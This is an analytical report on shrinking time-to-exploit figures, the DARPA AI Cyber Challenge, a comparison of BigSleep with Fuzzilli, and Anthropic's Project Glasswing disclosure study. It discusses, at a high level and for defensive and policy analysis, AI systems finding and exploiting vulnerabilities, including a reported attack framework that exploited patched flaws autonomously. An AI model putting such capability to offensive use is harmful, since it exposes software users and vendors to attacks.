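In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in a Microsoft database program, six months after Microsoft released a patch. Blaster appeared that August, 26 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In March 2004 the Witty worm attacked a security company's products one day after a flaw in them became public.

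The time between disclosure and attack shrank towards zero across those three worms, but the security company Mandiant later found an average of 63 days for 2018 and 2019. Worms are a poor basis for a trend because they are rare and conspicuous, while the slower, quieter attacks of the same years left little public record.

Mandiant, which investigates break-ins and now belongs to Google, has published averages for most years since.

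| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives the first two figures, Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives the next two, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the −1. Mandiant's summary of its latest annual report confirms the −7. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the −7 to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

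That is true of the flaws Mandiant counts, but a negative average is weak evidence for it. One flaw that attackers used for two years before the patch could make the average negative even if a dozen others were first exploited after their patches.

### Zero-days and n-days in one average

Mandiant's average covers only flaws that attackers have used, and it combines zero-days with n-days, so it can fall when the share of zero-days rises, even if nobody writes exploits any faster. Suppose that in one year attackers use two zero-days 30 days before the patch and eight n-days 10 days after it. The average is (2 × −30 + 8 × 10) / 10, or 2 days. If they use four zero-days and six n-days the next year, with the same intervals, the average falls to −6 days.

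According to Information Security Buzz, the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days rose from 62% in 2021 and 2022 to 70% in 2023. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, counts 97 zero-days and 41 n-days for 2023.

This change probably explains only part of the fall from 32 days to five. With each group's average unchanged, moving 8% of the flaws from one group to the other would lower the overall average by 27 days only if the two groups' averages were about 340 days apart. A gap that large is possible, since a few very late attacks can raise the n-day average a great deal, but more likely some of the intervals also shortened.

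The n-day figures support the view that attacks have become faster. CPO Magazine reports that attackers used 12% of the 2023 n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Only two of the 41 took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. The sample is small, but it is better evidence than the overall average because it excludes zero-days.

For a zero-day, the interval depends on how long the attack went unnoticed and how long the vendor then took to release a patch, and depends little on how fast anyone wrote the exploit. Mosk cites research that found a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 between the detection of such an attack and the patch. If vendors patch more slowly, the average time to exploit falls, which makes attackers appear faster.

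Better investigation of attacks has the same effect. In 2025 criminals broke into companies through Oracle's E-Business Suite, which runs functions such as finance and purchasing. Google's yearly review of zero-days, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), dates the earliest exploitation to 9 August but also reports suspicious activity from 10 July. Counting that activity as the first attack would make the interval 30 days more negative.

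Researchers also choose different flaws and starting points. The security company Rapid7 studied a selection of important vulnerabilities from 2022 and measured from public disclosure. TechTarget reports that attackers had used 56% of them within seven days, and that the median time to attack was one day. Mandiant's average for 2021 and 2022 was 32 days. Both figures can be right, since Mandiant studied different flaws and measured from the patch, and a mean gives more weight to late attacks than a median does.

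### The flaws that nobody attacks

The averages leave out most vulnerabilities because attackers never use them. Jay Jacobs and colleagues examined about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence of attacks on 5.5%. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's analysts observed attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026.

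The drop from 5.5% to 0.23% is weak evidence that software has become safer. Attackers had years to use the older flaws, but only weeks to use those disclosed in August 2026. The two figures also rely on different ways of recording attacks, and the number of disclosed flaws has grown enormously.

Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 57,883 new CVE records and 674 vulnerabilities newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026. The site advises against dividing one number by the other. CVE records have multiplied partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue them, and a catalogue may list an exploited vulnerability long after the first attack. Google counted only 141 exploited vulnerabilities over the same period, so the count of exploited vulnerabilities also varies widely by source.

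Although the average is minus seven days, attackers will probably never use the flaw that this week's patch for the newspaper's server fixes. But the server's administrator receives hundreds of patches, and she doesn't know which of them fix flaws that attackers will use or have already used.

### After the first attack

The first known use of a flaw may affect a single victim. In a 2012 study of records from 11 million Windows computers, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for about ten months on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks on each flaw rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

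As Rescorla argued, an attacker has reason to use a secret flaw sparingly. After disclosure there is no secret to protect, and other groups can exploit the flaw too. Measured by time to exploit, attackers were ahead by 19 days to 30 months on all 18 flaws, but most of the attacks came after disclosure. Much of the harm may still have come earlier, since the few early victims of a zero-day may be the ones an intelligence service most wants.

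Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2025 with a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which companies use to share documents. At least two groups exploited it before the patch and three more afterwards, according to Help Net Security. The flaw's time to exploit is negative, but an organisation that patched at once could still have avoided attacks by the three later groups.

Public exploit code makes it easier for later groups to attack the same vulnerability. The best-known collection is Metasploit, a free toolkit that H. D. Moore released in 2003 and that Rapid7 has owned since 2009. It packages exploits so a user can choose one and run it without understanding how it works. Defenders use it to check whether their machines are vulnerable and to convince managers that a patch is urgent.

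Attacks sometimes follow publication, as critics of such tools expect. In March 2023 the makers of a payment plug-in for WordPress, a program that runs many websites, patched a serious flaw in the plug-in. There were no known attacks on the flaw for more than three months. In early July a researcher explained how it worked, and others published exploit code, including a Metasploit module. Mass attacks began on 14 July and soon reached 1.3 million attempts in a day.

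The same summer, by contrast, exploit code for a flaw in Fortinet's network security devices was public within about a week of disclosure, but the first known attacks came about three months later. Exploiting this flaw took more skill, and attackers may have had easier ways into the same networks.

Mandiant included both cases in its analysis of 2023 and found no consistent link between the publication of exploit code and the date of the first attack. Jacobs and colleagues found public code for only about half of the exploited flaws in their study. Neither result rules out that public code affects the number of attacks. The skilled groups that attack first can often write their own exploits, so a toolkit should matter more to later attackers, who are not counted when only the first attack is measured.

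Attackers also continue to use old flaws. In the first week of September 2026, decoy computers recorded attempts to exploit flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to Zero Day Clock. The intelligence and security agencies of the "Five Eyes" (the United States and four allies) found that attackers have most success within two years of a flaw's disclosure. Schneier quotes this finding in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*. Most of the flaws that attackers used most often in 2023 began as zero-days, but they remained useful long after a patch existed.

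### WannaCry and the patch gap

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded money to restore them, spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had patched the flaw the worm exploited on 14 March, 59 days earlier.

WannaCry relied on an existing exploit for the difficult part of the attack. The NSA had developed it and reportedly used it for more than five years, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April, a month after the patch. Measured from the patch, the time to exploit is minus five years or more if the NSA's use counts, and 59 days if only the worm does. Neither figure measures how long it takes to turn a patch into an exploit, which the Carnegie Mellon group had done in minutes for simple cases in 2008.

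Most of the infected hospital computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. The health service's technology agency had warned hospitals to install it in March and again in April. Some hospitals had good reasons to delay, since a scanner's manufacturer may have to approve an update first. But many other organisations installed the patch in the 59 days before the attack and avoided infection.

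Patching has remained slow, even for flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2024 Verizon reported that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, and that 85% were still open after 30 days. Its 2025 report found that the median time to fix flaws in firewalls, remote-access devices and other equipment at the edge of a network was 32 days, and that organisations had fully fixed only 54% of them. Across the whole catalogue, the share fully fixed in 2025 was lower, at 26%.

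If 85% of vulnerabilities remain unpatched after a month, as Verizon's figure suggests, an attacker who strikes on the first day finds at most about a fifth more targets than one who waits 30 days. Attackers therefore gain little from speed against a typical organisation. As with exploits made from patches, faster exploitation mainly hurts organisations that update promptly. When attackers strike before a patch exists, prompt patching can shorten the attack but not prevent it.

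Governments have tried to narrow the gap with deadlines. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix newly catalogued flaws, normally within two weeks. CISA catalogues a flaw only when there is evidence that someone has exploited it, so the two weeks begin after the first attack. The deadline comes too late for the first victims, but it can protect agencies from the far more numerous later attacks that Bilge and Dumitras observed.

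*Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will shorten the time it gives vendors before it publishes a flaw. The standard period of 90 days will fall to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. A shorter period leaves attackers less time to find the same flaw while the vendor works on it, which matters more now that independent rediscovery seems to have become common. But if the vendor misses the deadline, the flaw becomes public before there is a patch. The policy also doesn't shorten the time users take to install a patch, so a clinic that takes thirty days to install one may face the same thirty days of exposure two months sooner.

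### Before language-model agents

Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 64 days of that fall had happened by 2024. Language-model agents can have had little to do with most of the fall up to 2024, because Rapid7's median was already one day when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider even 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Attackers did use language models for reconnaissance and to write persuasive messages and malware, but most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

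Other changes can explain much of the earlier fall in the time between disclosure and attack. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and describe the yearly total as higher than before 2021 but fairly stable since. More groups can now obtain them. In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools, and their customers, than to traditional government espionage groups. It also attributed nine to financially motivated groups, up from five the year before.

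Exploits also seem to pass between attack groups more quickly. Charrier and colleagues observe that separate Chinese espionage groups have begun using the same flaws closer to disclosure, and infer that the groups may be developing exploits faster and sharing them. Sharing could shorten the time from disclosure to widespread attack even if the first exploit took as long as ever to write.

Attackers also need less time per exploit, even without better tools, if they move from browsers to poorly protected appliances. About half of the 43 enterprise zero-days of 2025 were in security and networking products, where missing checks on input or permissions are common. Such flaws can let an attacker run commands reliably without having to control overwritten memory, which is laborious. Browser zero-days fell to under 10% of all zero-days. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger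 browser defences are working, though attackers may also have become better at hiding.

All these counts depend on attacks being detected. Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is probably too low, because most such devices cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an attack.

### The increase of 2026

The evidence for 2026 is different. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Markovic gives the main figures.

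| | All of 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates high risk | 28 | 75 |
| Zero-days, average per month | 8 | 11 |

Exploited vulnerabilities rose from about 10.6 a month to 17.6, and those rated high risk rose from 2.3 to 9.4, so high-risk flaws made up a larger share of the total. Google defines a high-risk flaw as one that gives attackers a notable and direct effect without major obstacles, and that they can usually exploit reliably and on a wide scale.

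Google's analysts, quoted by Greig, attribute the increase mainly to the rapid use of n-days "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Their numbers support this less clearly than the wording suggests. Eleven zero-days a month makes about 88 in eight months, which leaves 53 n-days. If the 127 exploited flaws of 2025 include the 90 zero-days in Google's yearly review, the other 37 were n-days. On that assumption, n-days more than doubled, from about three a month to between six and seven, while zero-days rose by a similar number, from 7.5 a month to 11. N-days grew much faster in proportion and accounted for about half of the increase. At 11 a month, the year would end with 132 zero-days, well above the 100 of 2023.

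The growth in n-days could also make time to exploit misleading in the opposite direction. In the invented example, the average was minus 6 days, with four zero-days used 30 days early and six n-days used after 10 days. Suppose better tools let attackers use sixteen n-days, each after only 5 days, while the four zero-days stay the same. The average rises to minus 2 days. Attackers are faster and exploit twice as many flaws, but judging by the published figure, defenders would seem to have gained four days.

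It is harder to say how much of the increase comes from language models. Google's analysts write only that "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI tools to study patches, announcements and published exploit code than to discover new zero-days. The increase is consistent with this, since a model can compare an n-day's patch with the old code. Google reported a more direct case in November. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. This case shows that attackers have begun to automate the work, but not how many of the 53 n-days involved a model.

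A simpler explanation is also possible: attackers had many more published flaws to choose from, because monthly disclosures doubled between January and August. If attackers exploited a constant share of them, the number of exploited n-days would have risen considerably even if people had written every exploit. Language models would still be partly responsible, because researchers used them to find many of the flaws, but the increase would then have come from defenders' tools.

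An AI research agent built by the firm Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and BeyondTrust's customers learned of it in February 2026. Google saw one group attack the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The speed alone is no evidence that these groups used AI, since attackers had already exploited more than half of the flaws in Rapid7's 2022 study within a week of disclosure.

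The case also does not show that the agent made things worse overall. Without it, the flaw might have stayed hidden for years, or an attacker might have found it first. But customers who could not patch within four days were exposed to attackers who might otherwise never have known about the flaw. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run commands remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes this largely to researchers pointing their agents at important infrastructure and the boundaries that protect it, where attackers also look for flaws.

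## The AI Cyber Challenge and the comparison of fuzzers with language models

By 2026 researchers were using language models to find many of the flaws that attackers and defenders then raced to exploit or patch. The effect on software security depends on which flaws the models find. If they mostly find what a fuzzer would have found anyway, software that defenders have fuzzed for years should hold up well against an attacker with a model. That software is less safe than its record suggests if the models find other flaws. The best public evidence comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, and a comparison of fuzzers with language models, which Google published in October 2026.

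### A contest for repairs

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, as a successor to its 2016 contest. Teams again built cyber reasoning systems, this time for real open-source software. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in the summer of 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real projects, including curl. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. Some tasks required a system to search a whole project, and others only a recent change to it.

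The competition's scoring favoured repair, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). An input that proved a flaw, usually by crashing the program, earned up to 2 points, and a patch earned up to 6. A system could gain up to 7 more by correctly matching its proofs and patches for the same flaw, or lose points by matching them wrongly. Submissions earned fewer points as the deadline approached, and inaccurate work reduced a team's score further, by about 6% if half its submissions were wrong.

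A damaged picture that used the image library's flaw to crash it would have earned at most 2 of these 15 points, and a working exploit would have earned nothing extra. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), explains that each system worked independently on the organisers' projects instead of attacking its rivals' software. Teams could still slightly lower one another's scores, because the organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from every team. No team had a live service to keep running, so, unlike in 2016, teams lost no points for downtime caused by patching.

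### Results of the final

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced 77% and 61%, then corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. At the semifinal a year earlier, 37% of the planted flaws were found and 25% were patched. The systems analysed 54 million lines of code in the final and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

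A defender would normally run one system, not seven. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, found 43 flaws and produced 31 correct patches.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11, all of them in Java projects. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which coordinated the reporting of flaws to maintainers. Engineers reproduced all 27, but maintainers had already fixed some of them, and OSS-Fuzz had already found another. Others were not security problems under the projects' own rules. Apache POI's developers, for example, tell users to expect any kind of error when the program processes a document, so an input that causes one does not count as a vulnerability.

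DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too favourable. According to AIxCC's August 2025 slides, a task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a supplied bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on only 590 submissions, right or wrong, excluding duplicates, or about $610 each. DARPA must therefore have counted duplicates or only part of the spending.

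Total spending per correct patch, including searches and failed attempts, is a more useful measure. Based on the figures in Zhang and colleagues' study, this was about $3,300 for Atlantis and $2,100 for Buttercup, the system from Trail of Bits that came second. Neither figure includes the two years of work spent building the systems.

### Which part did the work

The finalists combined fuzzing and language models in two main ways. Six teams had a model write starting inputs for their fuzzers, usually by writing a short program that produced a file in the right format. Five teams also built agents that read the code and tried to write a crashing input directly. If an agent's input came close but failed, the team could pass it to a fuzzer, which would try millions of variations.

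After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same projects three times, for up to six hours per fuzz target, to see how much the models had added.

| Language | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by the finalists | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing did badly in Java partly because the programs expected inputs with a more complicated structure. The finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to the language models, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that specified which code had just changed.

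Suppose the image library accepts only compressed picture data. If a fuzzer changes a compressed byte at random, the data usually fail to decompress, and the library rejects the file before reaching the faulty copying step. A language model can read the code, work out that a ten-by-ten picture needs 101 bytes of data to trigger the flaw, and write a program that compresses those bytes into a valid file. Several planted flaws were behind obstacles such as compression, text encodings and pattern checks.

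Symbolic execution used to be the main way past such obstacles. It found a third of Mayhem's bugs, but the part of Atlantis that used it contributed only 1.7% of the system's results, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Fuzzing remained important. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied on it and used language models only for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. It spent about $1,100 on models and its system found 41 flaws, while Team Atlanta spent $29,400 and its system, Atlantis, found 43. Nobody has tested the systems with one component removed at a time, so we can only infer how much the models contributed.

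The final scores don't measure technique well, because most of the gap between teams came from differences in reliability. Atlantis scored 392.8 points and Buttercup 219.4, but Buttercup and the third-placed system both stalled partway through, probably after one large project filled their disks. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came sixth because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its points for patches. Zhang and colleagues think that a system that reliably ran plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. Many of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, though members of two other finalist teams and the organisers also took part in the study.

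### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Before accepting a patch, an automatic system typically checks that the program still builds, that the input that crashed it no longer does, and that the project's own tests pass. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general patching agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, and had experts review the patches that passed every automatic check. They found 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%) wrong. The two highest-scoring finalists did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

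Some wrong patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without correcting the mistake that caused the loop. Other patches blocked only one of several ways to trigger the flaw. In libavif, an image library, one patch stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges, and no test detected the error.

These agents used models from 2025, but later work found similar problems. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that reviewers found 20% to 40% of 630 AI-generated patches wrong even though they had passed all automatic checks. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two newer models on six serious flaws from May 2026 onwards and also found that the models seldom repaired a flaw completely. They chose complex flaws, so the models probably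 repair ordinary ones more often.

Human-written patches fail too, but the 7% rate of incomplete fixes mentioned earlier suggests that AI-generated patches need more checking, although that figure excludes other kinds of mistake. A wrong patch can be worse than a late one. If the image library's maintainers publish a wrong patch, attackers can still use it to find the flaw, while the clinic waits thirty days for a repair that does not work.

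Review takes up much of the time that automation saves. Claude Code's patches cost Zhang and colleagues about $120 in model fees, and checking them took a person-week of expert work. Automation has made patches much cheaper to write, but the image library's volunteers still have to find time to check them.

### What became of the released systems

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems so that defenders could use them. More than six months after the contest, Chin and colleagues found all seven "largely unusable outside their original teams". The systems depended on cloud services that the organisers had since shut down, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Some teams had released simpler versions that could run on one computer. In its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, Trail of Bits offered the original Buttercup but warned that it "isn't terribly user friendly".

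Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a common framework called OSS-CRS to solve this problem. They moved the main parts of Atlantis to it, and each part took about one to four days of work. They then ran the ported system on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, on a single machine, for up to 24 hours and $50 of model fees per project. It found ten new bugs, three of high severity. When they published, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and had not yet responded to six.

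The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took over OSS-CRS in April 2026. By the time of Woeste's account, Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system, had found 62 in 26 projects, and maintainers had patched 36 of them.

These are real gains for the projects concerned, but most of the people running the systems were on the teams that built them, and there is little public evidence that maintainers have adopted them. DARPA and its partners tried to encourage adoption with another $1.4 million in prizes for teams that deployed their technology in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. Attackers can download the systems too, but they face the same difficulties in running them and would still have to turn a crash into an exploit.

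### BigSleep and Fuzzilli

The contest used planted flaws, which may differ from those that programmers leave by accident. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses every day on Chrome's V8 engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer for this type of engine, and its inputs are programs in JavaScript, the web's main programming language. BigSleep is a language-model system that reviews each day's code changes and writes a test to demonstrate any bug it finds. Both tools search newly added code and report to the same bug tracker, so Groß could compare their results from April to September 2026.

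| Reports, April to September 2026 | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 441 | 316 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes twice because the first two rows both include irrelevant reports. BigSleep's 441 reports include many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli leads among reports labelled as vulnerabilities, but many of these are duplicates or need no repair. One flaw can crash V8 in slightly different ways, and the reporting system may open a separate report for each. When developers repair the flaw, the tests in the duplicate reports stop failing and the system closes those reports, sometimes before anyone has looked at them.

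Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if developers had made at least one change to fix it and had not marked the report as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. About one in five of Fuzzilli's 178 reports met that standard, as did nearly half of BigSleep's 95.

A result of 45 to 37 is close to a tie, but it is a large change from 2024. In their announcement that year, quoted in Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, BigSleep's developers wrote that a fuzzer written for a particular target would probably be at least as effective as their system. Fuzzilli is such a fuzzer and has been in development for years. Groß could not say which tool is cheaper per vulnerability, because Google has put some work into making its fuzzing efficient but has not done the same for BigSleep.

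The overlap between what fuzzers and language models find matters more here than the totals. Both found 25% of the specific bugs in the bug tracker. This method tends to underestimate the overlap, presumably because once developers fix a bug that one tool found, the other can no longer report it. Groß also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to see which ones each approach could have found, and estimated the overlap at about 60%.

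BigSleep found 45 flaws and Fuzzilli found 37. If "overlap" means the share of all distinct flaws that both tools found, an overlap of 25% would mean that they found about 66 different flaws, with 16 found by both, 29 only by BigSleep and 21 only by Fuzzilli. An overlap of 60% would mean about 51 different flaws, with 14 found only by BigSleep and 6 only by Fuzzilli. In either case, a vendor that replaced its fuzzer with a language model would miss flaws that it used to catch. Groß recommends using both.

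Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* gives another reason to combine fuzzers with language models. In later tests, the team found seven vulnerabilities only by using agents and a fuzzer together. The agents were good at building a valid file for a particular purpose, and the fuzzer was good at trying millions of small changes to it.

### How much protection earlier fuzzing gives

Groß's comparison covers new code, so it does not directly measure what remains in old code after years of fuzzing, but other evidence does. Groß mentions that researchers have found hundreds and sometimes thousands of new bugs in well-fuzzed software. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that the maintainer of radare2, a free tool for analysing programs, had fuzzed it for years and had already fixed everything an OpenAI system found early in 2026. That autumn an Anthropic scanner sent 372 more reports,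 and the maintainer spotted no false alarms among them.

Some flaws survive fuzzing, and more machine time helps little, because they are logic bugs. These bugs break a program's own rules but, as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) adds that reaching one often takes several steps of reasoning, during which a fuzzer has no sign that it is getting closer.

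The V8 figures give a rough idea of how much of the defenders' earlier advantage remains. If Google had only ever used Fuzzilli, and an attacker then searched the same code with a system as good as BigSleep, Fuzzilli would already have removed between 16 and 31 of the 45 flaws the attacker could find, or about a third to two-thirds. The attacker would still find 14 to 29 flaws, compared with very few from repeating Google's fuzzing.

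This attacker is hypothetical. Google runs both tools to protect Chrome, and DARPA designed its contest to produce repairs, so neither set of results is direct evidence of how attackers use language models. The contest also gave its systems source code and ready-made fuzz targets, which someone attacking a commercial appliance would usually lack.

V8 is also a favourable case for fuzzing, because few programs have a fuzzer as specialised as Fuzzilli. Where fuzzing works less well, it has removed fewer of the flaws that a language model can find. In the contest's Java projects, plain fuzzing found 4 of the 18 planted flaws that it or the finalists could find. Even years of similar fuzzing might have given the maintainers little or no head start on the other 14, and the advantage would go to whoever first searched with a language model.

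## Project Glasswing: defenders given a stronger model first

In April 2026 Anthropic had a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could check their own products and open-source code. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's announcement, explains that Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted defenders to find and repair as much as they could before then.

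### Who got the model

The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

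Independent researchers who search other companies' software for bounties did not get the model. Firms in China and Russia did not get it either, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

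Outside tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing working exploits, it scored 57.2, according to figures Mosk collected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, Anthropic's best public model at the time 38.1, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 21.4.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese models performed as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore had only months to find and repair flaws before they lost their lead.

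### What the firms with access disclosed

Mosk used the programme to study what access to a stronger model does for defenders. His data cover all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. His main analysis compares 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM) to 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it.

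Mosk used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change seen in firms without Mythos Preview, because a simple before-and-after comparison would include the effects of everything else that changed in 2026. Suppose monthly disclosures rise from 30 to 90 at firms with access and from 10 to 15 at firms without it. Disclosures at the firms without access grew by half, so those at the other firms would presumably have reached 45 anyway. Access therefore doubled them, from 45 to 90. The method works only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no clear difference in their growth in the months before access, and he found no effect when he repeated the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier.

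He estimates that access raised disclosures by about 120%, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month over an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The extra flaws seem to have been new finds rather than old reports the firms had held back, because the median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32.

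The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The Chinese firms are much smaller, follow different disclosure rules and could not use any of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had also released a strong public model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting that month, the increase due to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%.

He also compared the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme in June. It gives an increase of about 40%, but the statistical evidence is weaker. At least one of the 26, Cloudflare, was already using the model by then, since Anthropic reported in May that the company had found 2,000 bugs with it. Such overlap makes the effect look smaller than it was, but Cloudflare can hardly have changed the result because it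 publishes only about one CVE a month. CVE counts can also miss a great deal of repair work, as Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs illustrate.

### Outside researchers and the speed of repair

Independent researchers now had to compete with the vendors' own teams. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had been credited with a flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Few seem to have stopped looking for flaws. If this is right, firms without the model gained some scrutiny from researchers the model had displaced. But part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Newcomers also more than filled the gap, and total outside reports to the 13 firms roughly tripled.

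Among the flaws Mosk could follow, the firms with access took no longer than before to fix flaws, relative to other vendors. His estimates, based on reporting and fix dates from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package software for users, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for these firms' flaws.

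Both measures leave out flaws that nobody had yet fixed or disclosed. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. By Mosk's estimate, the 13 firms were publishing only about 470 extra flaws a month. The gap is large enough to suggest a backlog missing from the public records, although the two groups are not the same.

### A smaller share exploited, but not fewer attacks

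Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, although the number of attacks did not fall by two thirds.

The number of flaws exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month before and after the launch. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 342 flaws a month, so about 1.9% were exploited within three months. If disclosures rise by two thirds, to 570 a month, and attackers still exploit 6.5, that share falls by 40%, to 1.1%.

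Dilution could account for the whole two-thirds drop. Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms runs into the summer. Over the six months after the launch, the average firm with access disclosed about 116 flaws a month, four times as many as before. If the number of attacks had stayed constant, this increase alone would have cut the share by three quarters.

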